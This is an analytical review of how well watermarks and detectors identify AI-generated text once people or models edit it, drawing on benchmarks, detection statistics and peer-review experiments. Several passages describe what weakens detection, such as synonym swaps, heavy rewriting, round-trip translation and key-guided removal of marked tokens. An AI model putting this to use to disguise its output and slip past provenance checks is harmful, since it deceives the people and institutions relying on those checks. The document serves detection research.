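A statistical watermark is convenient for working this out in numbers, because the developer puts the signal there and can know its strength. In a green-list watermark, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to choose part of its vocabulary at each step, and makes the tokens on that "green list" more probable. A person who doesn't know the key uses green tokens only by chance. The usual test, which *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) describes, counts the green tokens G and computes

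z = (G − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

where γ is the fraction of tokens that would be green by chance. Say γ is 25% and the watermark raises the fraction to 50% in fully marked text. In 200 tokens, chance alone gives 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1.

| Marked share | Expected green tokens in 200 | Expected z | Tokens needed for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 8.2 | 48 |
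| 50% | 75 | 4.1 | 192 |
| 25% | 62.5 | 2.0 | 768 |
| 10% | 55 | 0.8 | 4,800 |

A threshold of z = 4 would flag roughly one human text in 30,000. At that threshold, the test detects nearly every fully marked text of 200 tokens, about half of those that are half marked, and 3% of those that are a quarter marked. Lowering the threshold to z = 2.3, which allows 1% false positives, raises the detection rate for quarter-marked texts to about 39%. The marked portions carry an equally strong watermark in all of these texts.

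### Blocks and scattered words

The table ignores where the marked tokens are in the document, but their position matters a great deal. Suppose the 50 marked tokens form one paragraph. A tester who knows which paragraph to check finds 25 green tokens where chance predicts 12.5, which gives a z of 4.1, compared with 2.0 for the whole document.

The tester usually doesn't know where the marked passage is and has to search for it. A 200-token text contains 151 windows of 50 tokens, and human text could look marked by chance in any of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the rate for the whole document at 1%, each window must then reach a z-score of about 3.8 instead of 2.3, and the marked paragraph barely does. The bell curve sets the threshold slightly too low for windows this short, and an exact calculation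 requires 26 green tokens, one more than the paragraph has on average. If the tester doesn't know the passage's length either and tries all 20,100 possible windows, the threshold rises to 4.9 and the paragraph usually goes undetected. These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because overlapping windows share most of their tokens and the tests therefore aren't independent.

A coarser search runs fewer tests, which allows a lower threshold. *TextSeal2* (2026) describes a watermark detector that tries windows of length L₀, 2L₀, 4L₀ and so on, moving each by half its length. That makes about 4n/L₀ tests, or 16 here with L₀ = 50, and the threshold falls to about 3.2. But the windows may not line up with the machine-made passage. In the worst case, a quarter of the best window is human text, and the window's expected z is 3.1.

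If the marked tokens are scattered evenly, searching for a high-scoring window doesn't help, because any 50-token window contains 12 or 13 of them and has an expected z of about 1. Real scattering weakens the evidence further because the green list depends on the preceding tokens. When a person changes a token, the test also reconstructs the wrong list for the tokens after it. If each list depends on one preceding token and a random quarter of the original tokens survive, only a sixteenth of the positions keep both their original token and the one before it. The expected z for the whole document falls from 2.0 to 0.5.

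Writers who work with a model do produce scattered text, as the frequent switches of authorship in Dycke and colleagues' logs show.

### Where real text departs from the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that each token gives independent evidence. A repeated phrase violates this assumption because the same context produces the same green list, so the test counts the same chance match several times. Some generators therefore mark a token only if its context hasn't occurred earlier in the text, which keeps the test valid but leaves fewer marked tokens to detect.

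It also assumes that the share of green tokens in human text is exactly γ. *BiMarker* (2025) found that the number of green tokens in human text varies with the prompt, and that human and watermarked texts on the same prompt tend to have high or low counts together. A fixed 25% is therefore a simplification, and the tester usually can't correct it without the prompt, which they rarely have.

The strength of a watermark also varies with the kind of text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Newton's most famous work, where the word after "Principia" has to be "Mathematica", so there is no choice of word in which to hide a mark. Facts and code carry less watermark than less constrained prose, so two documents with the same machine-made share can contain very different amounts of evidence.

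Token scores are less independent in detectors that work without a watermark, because an unusual topic or a quotation affects a whole run of tokens. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.2 that fades geometrically with distance, 300 tokens provide only as much evidence as 200 independent ones.

Differences between writers are a more serious problem, because a longer text doesn't average them out. Some people write more predictably than others. Suppose machine documents score, on average, three standard deviations above human ones, where the standard deviation measures how much the scores of very long human documents vary. Suppose also that the scores of machine documents vary by the same amount. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would then catch about 75% of wholly machine-written documents. If only a quarter of each document is machine-written, the difference shrinks to 0.75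 standard deviations and the detector catches about 6%, no matter how long the documents are. The 1/ε² rule is optimistic for such detectors, since it implies that enough text will always solve the problem.

### Watermark tests on edited text

Researchers have measured how quickly editing weakens a watermark. Much of this work uses the Gumbel-max watermark, proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. At each step, a secret key assigns every candidate token a number between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the largest value of log(number)/probability. Averaged over keys, each token still comes up as often as it would without the watermark. Someone with the key can look up the numbers for the tokens on the page. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in human text but tend to be high in watermarked text.

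*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 1,000 watermarked texts of 400 tokens each, written by the small open model OPT-1.3B. At a false positive rate of 1%, an existing test caught 87.8% of the texts. After a script replaced a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms, the test caught 64.7%. When the script instead replaced the 5% that carried the strongest evidence of the watermark, it caught 30.2%. Finding those tokens requires the watermark's secret key.

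The context effect could explain why a 5% edit causes a loss in recall as large as 23 percentage points. If each score depends on a token and the four before it, only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the scores survive the edit, so about 23% of the signal is lost. On a bell-curve approximation, losing that much of the signal corresponds to the 23-point fall in recall.

Part of the weakness comes from the test, which adds up scores from every token, including the many that carry no evidence. Li, Ruan and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution of the numbers with the even spread expected of human text, and look for the part where the two differ most. They proved that this works in some cases where sums fail. For example, suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and the model gave its top choice a probability of about 97.5% at each step. Ignoring constant factors, a sum needs about 40% of the signal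 to survive editing, while their test needs about 6%. When several tokens are plausible at most steps, however, both tests follow the same 1/ε² rule.

Detection can require less text than the 1/ε² rule implies if the model sometimes picks rare words. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to models with many improbable alternatives at each step. One such token can be strong evidence by itself, so as the machine-made share ε shrinks, the required length grows more slowly than 1/ε², though still faster than 1/ε.

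### Estimating the marked share and finding the marked words

In *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that the scores from a green-list watermark can't be used to determine how much of a text is marked. In the example above, a text in which 31.25% of the tokens are green could be one-quarter marked at the 50% rate, one-eighth marked at a 75% rate, or fully marked by a model that had few choices and reached only 31.25%. Each token is either green or not, so all three texts produce the same data.

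Gumbel-max scores contain more information because they are continuous. Scores near zero almost never occur in marked text unless the model was nearly certain of the token, so their frequency can be used to estimate the human share. If 10% of scores in human text are below 0.1, but only 6% of the document's scores are, then about 60% of the document's scores look human and 40% look marked. The paper's best method refines this estimate by using the whole range of scores.

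On news-style text from OPT-1.3B, the method's average error was 0.4 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and 3.9 points at 0.7. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens. An older method that labels every token and counts the labels was off by 25 and 12 points at the same temperatures. The small errors probably don't apply to a single essay, because they appear to come from pooling 500 documents of 500 tokens each. Random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of text, so the 0.4-point error could be around 9 points for one document.

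The estimates also refer to surviving scores, which can be far fewer than surviving tokens. Editing one token can spoil its own score and the scores of all later tokens whose context includes it. A document that is 80% machine text by word count can therefore have a much lower share of surviving scores. The method also assumes that edits occur at about the same rate throughout, which is false if, for example, people edit the openings of their paragraphs more heavily than the rest.

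Finding the individual marked words is harder still. Blanchet and colleagues distinguish between detecting a mark in a text, locating at least some marked positions with few false ones among them, and correctly sorting nearly all positions as marked or unmarked. They proved that under some conditions a test can detect a mark even though no rule that judges each position by its own score can reliably locate a single marked position. Under their model, such rules can never sort nearly all positions correctly, however long the text is.

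With a Gumbel-max watermark, a token is stronger evidence of machine writing when the model gave it a low probability. If the model chose a token it had given a 1% probability, the token's number is typically about 0.993, and a human-written token has a number that high less than 1% of the time. If the model gave the token a 90% probability, the typical number is 0.54, compared with 0.5 for human text. A rule that catches these high-probability tokens will also flag about half of the human-written ones.

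The experiments used 1,000 marked texts of 400 tokens from OPT-1.3B, with between 10% and 40% of the tokens randomly replaced. Each method was allowed to mistakenly flag 5% of the unmarked positions.

| Method | Marked positions found, temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT (Blanchet and colleagues) | 43% | 20% | 12% |
| WISER | 20% | 12% | 9% |
| AOL | 3% | 4% | 4% |

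At a temperature of 0.5, even SPOT isn't far above the 5% that random flagging would achieve. These figures are also favourable, because the researchers tuned every method and reported its best result. The edits were random tokens from the vocabulary, which no human editor would insert, so the results measure the effect of broken contexts and are a poor guide to actual revision.

The impossibility result does not rule out methods that use neighbouring tokens. One such method, WISER, from *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025), searches for contiguous stretches of watermarked text. It did worse than SPOT at a temperature of 1 because the surviving signal was fragmented, but it could well do better on a document with one pasted paragraph. Zeng, Liu and colleagues found in *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (2024) that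 detectors that judge sentences by their style have a similar problem with fragments.

### Watermarks in deployed models

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that current Claude models and many older ones watermark their text, partly to comply with EU law. It warns that a mark may go undetected if the passage is very short, heavily edited or mixed into other writing. Only eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, can use the detector, and Anthropic's two pages give no detection rates for mixed text, so outsiders can't yet compare the theory of dilution with practice.

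The watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses. If Claude corrects ten words in a 500-word essay, the marked share is at most about 2%. Claude's scheme differs from the green-list example, but with that example's signal strength, the expected z would be 0.3, and reaching 4 at the same share would take 120,000 tokens. Anthropic says that proofreading may leave too few marked words to detect. By contrast, Claude chooses every word of a translation, even though a person wrote the original. The translation's watermark can therefore be as strong as that of a text Claude wrote from a one-line prompt, and the detector can't distinguish between the two.

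## When a model rewrites human text

When a model rewrites a person's whole draft, some evidence is consistent with the result being diluted AI-generated text, which gives detectors a weaker signal in proportion to how many of the person's words survive. But on some measures, even very heavy editing doesn't make a human draft resemble generated text.

### The same instruction on human and machine drafts

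Many tests of rewriting start from machine text, because the testers have in mind someone who wants to hide it. Perrone and Romano built the ARB benchmark to compare that case with a rewritten human draft. They took 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, 600 each from BBC news articles, Reddit stories and web pages, and ran them through four small open-weight models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). For every pairing of a human text with a model, the benchmark holds four matched versions:

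1. the human original;
2. a text that the model generated from the topic alone, such as the news summary or the story prompt;
3. the model's rewrite of the human original;
4. the model's rewrite of its own generated text.

The two rewriting prompts were nearly the same. Both contained instructions to keep the meaning and facts, add nothing, drop nothing important, and change the wording and sentence structure where possible. Neither mentioned detectors or included a request for human-sounding prose.

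The table gives recall at 1% false positives, with AUROC for rewritten human text in the last column. RADAR is a neural detector trained to withstand paraphrasing.

| Detector | Generated text | Rewritten machine text | Rewritten human text | AUROC, rewritten human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% | 0.87 |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% | 0.67 |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% | 0.60 |

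Two older neural detectors caught less than 3% of every kind of machine text, so their results reveal nothing about rewriting.

The detectors still catch most of the control texts, which are machine-written texts that a model then rewrote, so one more pass through a model isn't enough to remove the signs of machine writing. RADAR loses only two points on these texts, so its training seems to have worked for the case its developers had in mind. That training doesn't help when a person wrote the draft.

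The control is less conclusive than it first appears, because the models changed the human drafts more than their own. Perrone and Romano measured the changes with an edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, as a fraction of length. The distance was 0.60 for the human drafts and 0.35 for the machine drafts. The rewritten human texts were also about 20% shorter than the originals. If the distance is relative to the longer text, as is usual, about half of the tokens in a typical rewritten human draft are still the person's own, whereas all the tokens in a rewritten machine draft come from a model.

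A rough calculation suggests that dilution alone could explain all of Fast-DetectGPT's loss and much of the loss for Binoculars and RADAR. If the surviving human words score like human text and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, halving the signal would cut Fast-DetectGPT's recall from 91% to 31%, almost exactly what Perrone and Romano found. It would cut Binoculars' recall to 34% and RADAR's to 17%, compared with the 15% and 12% they found. ARB alone doesn't establish that editing leaves a different kind of trace.

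It is also unclear how the difference in strength between the two rewrites affects detection. A heavier rewrite leaves fewer human words, which should make detection easier, so matching the two rewrites might even widen the gap. But a model that has to avoid the original phrasing may use words to which it would otherwise assign a lower probability, and that would make its text harder to detect. Perrone and Romano don't claim that human origin alone causes the loss, and they call for rewrites of matched strength. That experiment would be hard to run, since models tend to change human text more than their own under the same instruction, presumably because their own text is already worded the way they would word it. A detector called RAIDAR uses this tendency as its signal.

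### The style of generated and edited text

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, looked for a difference in kind. They measured 14 simple features of style in about 45,000 Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, research paper abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. People wrote 5,000 of these texts, and eight open-weight models generated the rest.

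They had three of the models (Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B) edit 1,000 of the human texts, using 31 instructions that ranged from fixing the spelling to adding a touch of humour. Each instruction was used with three target amounts of change, which produced 279,000 edited texts. They set aside the edits of 20 source documents to train classifiers and analysed the remaining 273,420.

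Three of the features matter most here:

- Lexical diversity is the number of distinct words divided by the number of all words.
- Entropy is −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the fraction of the text's words that are the word w. It is high when a text spreads its words evenly over a large vocabulary.
- Lexical density is the fraction of words that carry content, as opposed to words like "the" and "of".

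This entropy measures how varied a text's vocabulary is, not how well a language model can predict its words. AI-generated text can have high entropy and low perplexity at once because it can use a varied vocabulary and still be easy to predict word by word.

Generated texts averaged one standard deviation above human texts in entropy and two in lexical diversity. A simple classifier (logistic regression on the 14 features) told the two groups apart with 91.7% accuracy. Entropy and lexical diversity stayed near the top of the feature ranking whichever model or type of text the researchers left out.

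Shan and colleagues conclude that editing doesn't push human writing toward a weaker version of the generated style. Compared with its human source, the average edited text was slightly more diverse (an effect size of +0.24) and had lower entropy (−0.28). The largest change was a drop in lexical density (−3.10). These effect sizes are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so they aren't on the same scale as the one and two standard deviations for generated text.

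The large average drop in lexical density that the paper reports can't be right if its breakdowns by edit category and text type are correct. Density rises in seven of the eight edit categories and barely changes in the eighth, and it rises in four of the five text types. Until someone resolves this conflict, it is best not to rely on the claim that edited text has fewer content words.

The fall in entropy may also be due to shortening, since most kinds of edit made the texts shorter. Cutting a text removes repeated words, which raises the ratio of distinct words to all words, and leaves a smaller vocabulary, which lowers entropy. Shortening alone would therefore produce small rises in diversity and falls in entropy. The results for different instructions fit this explanation, as entropy fell most when the instruction was to be concise (−0.61) and rose when it was to add detail (+0.47). Shan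 and colleagues checked that length didn't drive their results for generated text, but those checks didn't cover editing.

For a more direct test that doesn't depend on any single feature, Shan and colleagues sorted the edited texts by how much of the wording had changed and ran two detectors on them. One was the classifier they had trained on human and generated text, and the other was EditLens, a neural detector designed to estimate how heavily a model has edited a text.

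| Share of words changed | Classed as generated, 14 features | Classed as generated, EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| 20–40% | 17.3% | 64.1% |
| 40–60% | 26.9% | 85.8% |
| 60–80% | 32.4% | 94.3% |
| Over 80% | 26.5% | 92.0% |

The middle column levels off at about a third, although this classifier usually recognises wholly generated text. If edited text were diluted generated text, the column should keep climbing toward the rate for wholly generated text. A model can replace most of the words in a human draft and the result still has a human profile on these features, perhaps because the order of ideas, the sentence boundaries and the length all come from the draft. The EditLens column looks much closer to what dilution would produce. Whether edited text resembles generated text therefore depends on what the detector measures.

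Shan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same features to sort texts into three classes. Each row shows where the texts of one kind ended up:

| True class | Classed as human | Classed as edited | Classed as generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.5% | 19.1% | 6.4% |
| Edited | 31.9% | 62.6% | 5.5% |
| Generated | 5.0% | 5.8% | 89.2% |

This classifier mislabeled edited texts as human almost six times as often as it mislabeled them as generated. The drawback of having a class for edited text is that the classifier also put one in five wholly human texts in it.

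### Combining style features with a neural detector

The 14 features distinguish edited text well from generated text but poorly from human text, while EditLens does the reverse. The table shows the version of EditLens built on Llama 3.2 3B, and recall is measured with errors on the other class limited to 1%.

| Method | Human vs edited, AUROC | Human vs edited, recall | Edited vs generated, AUROC | Edited vs generated, recall |
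|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 features | 0.80 | 17.5% | 0.98 | 78.5% |
| EditLens | 0.97 | 76.0% | 0.85 | 6.9% |
| Average of both scores | 0.94 | 56.0% | 0.99 | 86.7% |

One reason is that EditLens works on the words themselves, while none of the 14 features measures which words a text contains. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" was 21 times as common.

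Shan and colleagues' claim that combining EditLens with the style features substantially improves performance holds for telling edited text from generated text, but not for telling it from human text. On that second task, averaging the scores did worse than using EditLens alone, losing 20 points of recall at 1% false positives. Someone who needs both distinctions would do better to use EditLens first, to decide whether a model touched the text, and then the style features, to decide whether the model edited or generated it.

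The test also slightly favours both methods, because the editing instructions came from EditLens's own test collection, and the edited texts used to train and test the feature classifier came from the same 20 source documents. On edits of the other 980 documents, the features still distinguished between 92% and 94% of edited texts from generated ones at every level of editing.

### Commercial detectors on polished peer reviews

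All of these editing models are open-weight, and the ones in ARB are tiny by current standards. The generated style already seems less distinct in stronger models. The feature classifier's accuracy fell to 79.5% on text from GPT-OSS 120B, 82.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% on GPT-5.4-mini. Shan and colleagues tested the last two only on writing text, not on editing it.

Saha and colleagues tested newer editing models and commercial detectors on peer reviews. The models polished human reviews, wrote reviews from the paper under review alone, and wrote reviews from a short list of points that a human reviewer had made. The table shows how often each detector returned "AI" for text from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open-weight models. "Mixed" verdicts don't count.

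| Detector | Written from the paper alone | Expanded from a reviewer's points | Human review, polished | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

The expanded reviews help with the question that ARB left open. Their central judgements came from a person, yet the detectors flagged them almost as often as reviews written with no human involvement. Rewritten text evidently escapes detectors because the model keeps or adapts the sentences of a complete human draft, not because the ideas are human. The comparison is imperfect because the model also had the paper and turned about 160 words of notes into 680 words of review, so it must have added material of its own.

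Not every detector shows a loss as large as the one in ARB. Fast-DetectGPT caught less than a third of the rewritten human texts in ARB, but Pangram flagged most of the lightly rewritten abstracts in the study by Karr and colleagues.

How often a commercial detector flags rewritten text depends on which model did the rewriting. Pangram labeled as "AI" 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those polished by the open-weight Qwen 3 30B. Two reviewers who follow the same rule in the same way can therefore differ about tenfold in their risk of being flagged by Pangram because they use different chatbots. GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 9.2% for Qwen. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts,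 but that the share of rewritten abstracts it passed as fully human varied strongly from one model version to the next.

The detector's verdict also depends on the tool used to edit the text. When Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion that the grammar checker Grammarly made on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 89 of them "human", 11 "mixed" and none "AI". To imitate a reviewer who writes in another language, they translated English reviews into Chinese and back with two services. Pangram labelled 1.1% or 4.5% of the results "AI", depending on which service translated in which direction. When they asked a model to polish reviews with British spelling, short sentences and no em-dashes, Pangram labelled 2.4% of the results "AI".

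A model asked to polish a review can also change its meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer wrote that some results "look good" while admitting to little expertise in the area. The model, whose prompt didn't explicitly tell it to preserve the content, turned this into a recommendation to reject because the experiments weren't convincing. Labeling such a review "AI" is partly justified, even if the reviewer meant to follow the rules. However, Saha and colleagues checked the flagged reviews behind the 3% figures by hand and found no new technical content in them.

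They also gave the likelihood-based detectors part of the missing prompt, namely the abstract, introduction and conclusion of the paper under review. Fast-DetectGPT then caught slightly more of the generated reviews, but its flag rate on polished human reviews rose from 4.6% to 9.5%. This makes sense, since human reviews also discuss the paper, and their technical terms become easier to predict once the detector has those sections.

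A RoBERTa network trained on reviews with every level of AI help did better, flagging 1.4% of polished human reviews and catching at least 99.9% of the generated and expanded ones. But its results became erratic on a model whose reviews were left out of the training data. It flagged 1.6% of polished reviews when that model was GPT-5 and 11.5% when it was Qwen, so a conference can't know in advance how often the network would flag reviews polished by a new model.

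*SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for mathematical writing, reports the same weakness on these reviews. Its detector often classified the polished ones as "AI", and the paper calls their "human" label inherently subjective.

### Frontier models as detectors

Until recently, chatbots were poor at telling whether a text was AI-generated. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) shows that this has changed. The researchers gave current models one document at a time, with a single prompt and no search or other tools, and asked separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. The 36,427 documents came from 24 public datasets, including ARB, the Shan corpus and the peer reviews.

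One group of 8,539 documents has human ideas in AI prose, meaning a model wrote, rewrote or polished what a person had to say. The table shows how often each system was right. ProseLens is a trained detector.

| System | Prose of human texts | Prose of wholly AI texts | Prose of texts with human ideas and AI prose | Ideas in those same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 98.9% | 83.3% | 96.6% |
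| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 82.4% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 97.3% | 81.3% | 98.0% |
| ProseLens | 99.9% | 93.9% | 45.7% | – |

The gap between the middle columns appeared in all ten models that Desai and colleagues ran on the full collection, and it was wider in the weaker ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, dropped from 90% to 39%. So the difficulty with rewritten human text isn't limited to perplexity methods or to small generators.

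But it is much smaller in the best systems. With false positives capped at 1%, Opus 5.5 caught 96.1% of the texts with AI prose. Even if every text it missed belonged to the human-ideas group, it must have caught at least 88% of that group. Fast-DetectGPT scored 31% and Binoculars 15% on ARB, which has a different mix of texts, but the mix probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Much of what ARB measured was a limit of those detectors.

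Some of the remaining errors are hardly errors, because the datasets count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose. In one of them, OpAI-Bench, the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. For this reason Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, don't score Pangram on this group, because it reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing. The datasets are also public, so the models may have been trained on some of the texts. Accuracy held up on 200 newer stories, but these were either published by people or generated by models, so they don't test rewriting.

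Dates in a person's draft survive a model's rewrite, and Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before chatbots existed as proof that a text was human. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy on the prose was 80% overall and 35% when it used this argument, but the date probably didn't decide the verdict. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

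For a rule that permits polishing, the question about ideas is the more relevant one. As the last column of the table shows, the three frontier models wrongly attributed the ideas to AI in 2.0% to 3.4% of the texts where a person had supplied them. Pangram and GPTZero return "AI" for polished reviews at about the same rate. If peer reviews behave like the rest of the collection, a conference that punished reviewers on the verdict about ideas could therefore expect roughly as many false accusations as with those detectors. The three models also attributed the ideas to a person in 5.5% to 7.5% of the wholly AI texts.

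## When people edit, and when revisions accumulate

Experiments on rewriting usually compare a human draft with one finished rewrite. But people often go back to a model several times, perhaps to polish a few sentences, then to shorten a section, then to make the whole text more formal. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpAI-Bench, which keeps every version of a document through a series of revisions like this. A larger share of machine-written text didn't reliably make the documents easier to detect, and for some detectors it made them harder to detect.

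### Eight rounds of editing by a model

The benchmark starts from 15,722 human-written student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts, each at least ten sentences long. For each document, a script put the sentences in a random order and, over eight rounds, sent a growing share of them to a model (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash). The model rewrote one sentence at a time and had to keep the facts.

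Each round used one of five kinds of edit: polishing, paraphrasing, changing the style, compressing or expanding. The model edited the newly chosen sentences and re-edited all the earlier ones. By the last round, some sentences had been rewritten eight times and others had been polished once. The main collection has 279,794 versions, including the originals.

Bsharat and colleagues then asked three language models to label each sentence as human or AI. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash on the student essays, with F1 out of 100:

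| Latest edit | Sentences edited by a model | F1 | Accuracy | Edited sentences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 15% | 9.5 | 82.6% | about 5% |
| Paraphrase | 25% | 46.3 | 80.8% | 38% |
| Change style | 40% | 71.5 | 81.0% | 62% |
| Compress | 50% | 53.6 | 67.3% | 41% |
| Expand | 60% | 70.9 | 73.5% | 61% |
| Change style | 75% | 82.0 | 76.9% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 90% | 63.3 | 52.7% | 49% |
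| Polish | 100% | 57.9 | 43.1% | 43% |

(The 5% is an estimate from the F1 and accuracy in the same row.)

Gemini found a smaller fraction of the edited sentences when the model had edited every sentence than when it had edited 40% of them. Gemini wrongly flagged only 0.9% of sentences in untouched essays. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse at the compression round. On government reports, GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 0.5 after compression to 33.0 after expansion in the next round.

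Both peaks in the table come right after a change of style, where the prompt asked for formal writing. Formal sentences probably stand out in a student essay, but they wouldn't in a news article or a government report, where Gemini's F1 stayed below 46.

The three models ran with little or no reasoning, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. In a sample from the collection that Desai and colleagues used, which includes OpAI-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose in 81% of the texts with human ideas. But it was judging whole documents, which is easier than finding the edited sentences.

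### What accuracy and F1 hide

Accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions as the machine share grows, even if a detector's behaviour stays the same. SeqXGPT, a sentence-level detector, labels nearly every sentence "human", so its accuracy on essays fell from 82% in the first edited version, where few sentences were AI-edited, to 0.4% in the last, where all were.

GenAI-Sentence has the opposite problem. It flagged 79% of the sentences in untouched government reports. Its F1 rose with every round of revision, from 29.0 to 88.9, but a program that flagged every sentence would start at about the same F1 and rise to 100. The last column of the Gemini table is therefore more informative than the F1 column. It gives the fraction of edited sentences found, which doesn't rise just because more sentences have been edited.

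OpAI-Bench labels a whole document "AI" if a model has edited even one sentence, so its labelling threshold τ is practically zero, as in MixSet and DetectRL. A detector that classifies the most lightly edited version as human is counted as missing AI text, even though the model typically changed only 2% of the document's words (roughly one word in eight within the polished sentences).

Since every edited version counts as AI, a test on one version contains no human documents and can't produce a false positive. Precision is then always 1, and F1 depends only on recall:

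F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

The untouched originals have to supply the missing comparison. Here are the results for Fast-DetectGPT on news articles:

| Sentences edited by a model | Articles flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.7% | – |
| 15% | 48.5% | 65.0 |
| 25% | 32.4% | 48.0 |
| 50% | 22.2% | 35.1 |
| 75% | 20.8% | 32.9 |
| 100% | 23.9% | 35.2 |

At this threshold, Fast-DetectGPT was close to guessing, because it flagged almost the same fraction of untouched articles as edited ones. Bsharat and colleagues nevertheless read its F1 of 65.0 as a sign that it detects early edits.

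In the later rows, Fast-DetectGPT flagged fully edited articles half as often as the human originals, and fully edited essays, reports and abstracts less often than unedited ones. A more likely cause than dilution is that the newer editing models use words that Fast-DetectGPT's older scoring model predicts poorly. Mixing in human words can weaken the signal from machine words but can't reverse it. When small open-weight models rewrote texts in the ARB benchmark, Fast-DetectGPT mostly scored the rewritten versions higher than the originals.

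RADAR's results depended heavily on the type of text. It flagged 29% of untouched essays and 56% of fully edited ones, but no more than 2% of any version of the news articles, reports and abstracts.

### Separating share, kind of edit and history

In the main series, the share of edited sentences, the kind of edit and the number of earlier rewrites all change together. Any of them could have caused the drop at the compression round, which is also the round where half the sentences are edited. Bsharat and colleagues ran three further comparisons, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the editor.

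One test applied a single kind of edit and varied the share of sentences edited. Detection of edited sentences didn't generally collapse at 50%, so an even mix of human and machine sentences isn't enough to cause the drop in detection. Another test fixed the share at 25%, 50% or 75% and compared compression, paraphrase and expansion. The language models used as detectors were generally worst at detecting compressed sentences and best at detecting expanded ones, especially at the higher shares. Some of the other detectors did poorly on all three.

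To isolate the effect of earlier revisions, they kept the same schedule but made each version directly from the human original. The curves became smoother, and the drop at compression shrank but didn't disappear. Repeated rewriting therefore seems to deepen the drop but doesn't seem to be its only cause. None of the comparisons reversed the order of the edits, for example by expanding a text before compressing it, so it is unclear whether order itself matters.

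OpAI-Bench measures the machine share in sentences, which weakens its comparison between kinds of edit. The prompts asked for compressed sentences with 60–80% of the original words and expanded ones with 120–150%. A 20-word sentence would shrink to 12–16 words, many of them probably the human writer's, or grow to 24–30, with several new words from the model. Two documents with the same share of edited sentences can therefore contain very different amounts of machine-chosen text, and the smaller amount in compressed documents would also make them harder to detect. So the experiment shows that the share of edited sentences is a poor guide to detectability. Counting the words the model chose might work better, although it wouldn't explain the Fast-DetectGPT results.

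Informal trials by Las Vergnas suggest that commercial detectors respond to more than the share of AI text. GPT paraphrased one human text several times, and Pangram rated the results anywhere from entirely human to entirely AI. In another trial, deleting four subheadings from a machine translation lowered its score from 50% to 32%.

### People editing machine drafts

All the edits in OpAI-Bench come from models. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which a person revises a machine draft. Ten open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters responded to 2,187 prompts that came with human answers. The prompts covered creative writing, rewriting, summaries and questions. Twenty-five experienced editors then corrected the facts, removed repetition and improved the style. For comparison, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o edited the same drafts with three different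 prompts.

The table shows how well four of the detectors separated each kind of text from the human answers, measured by AUROC. MAGE and AIGC MPU are trained classifiers.

| Detector | Machine draft | Edited by a person | Edited by Llama | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Log-likelihood (Qwen2 7B) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| MAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
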